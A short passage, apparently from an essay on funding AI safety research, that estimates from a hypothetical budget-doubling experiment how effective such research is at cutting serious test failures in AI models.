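The experiment would also provide a first measurement of the effectiveness that Jones had to assume. If doubling the budget cut serious failures from 10% of tests to 9%, the effectiveness would be about 0.15, fifteen times the value in his lower bound. This figure would be only a rough guide, because a failure in a test isn't a catastrophe. But if the advantage disappeared with each more capable model, more money for the same kind of research would be hard to justify, however well it worked on existing models.
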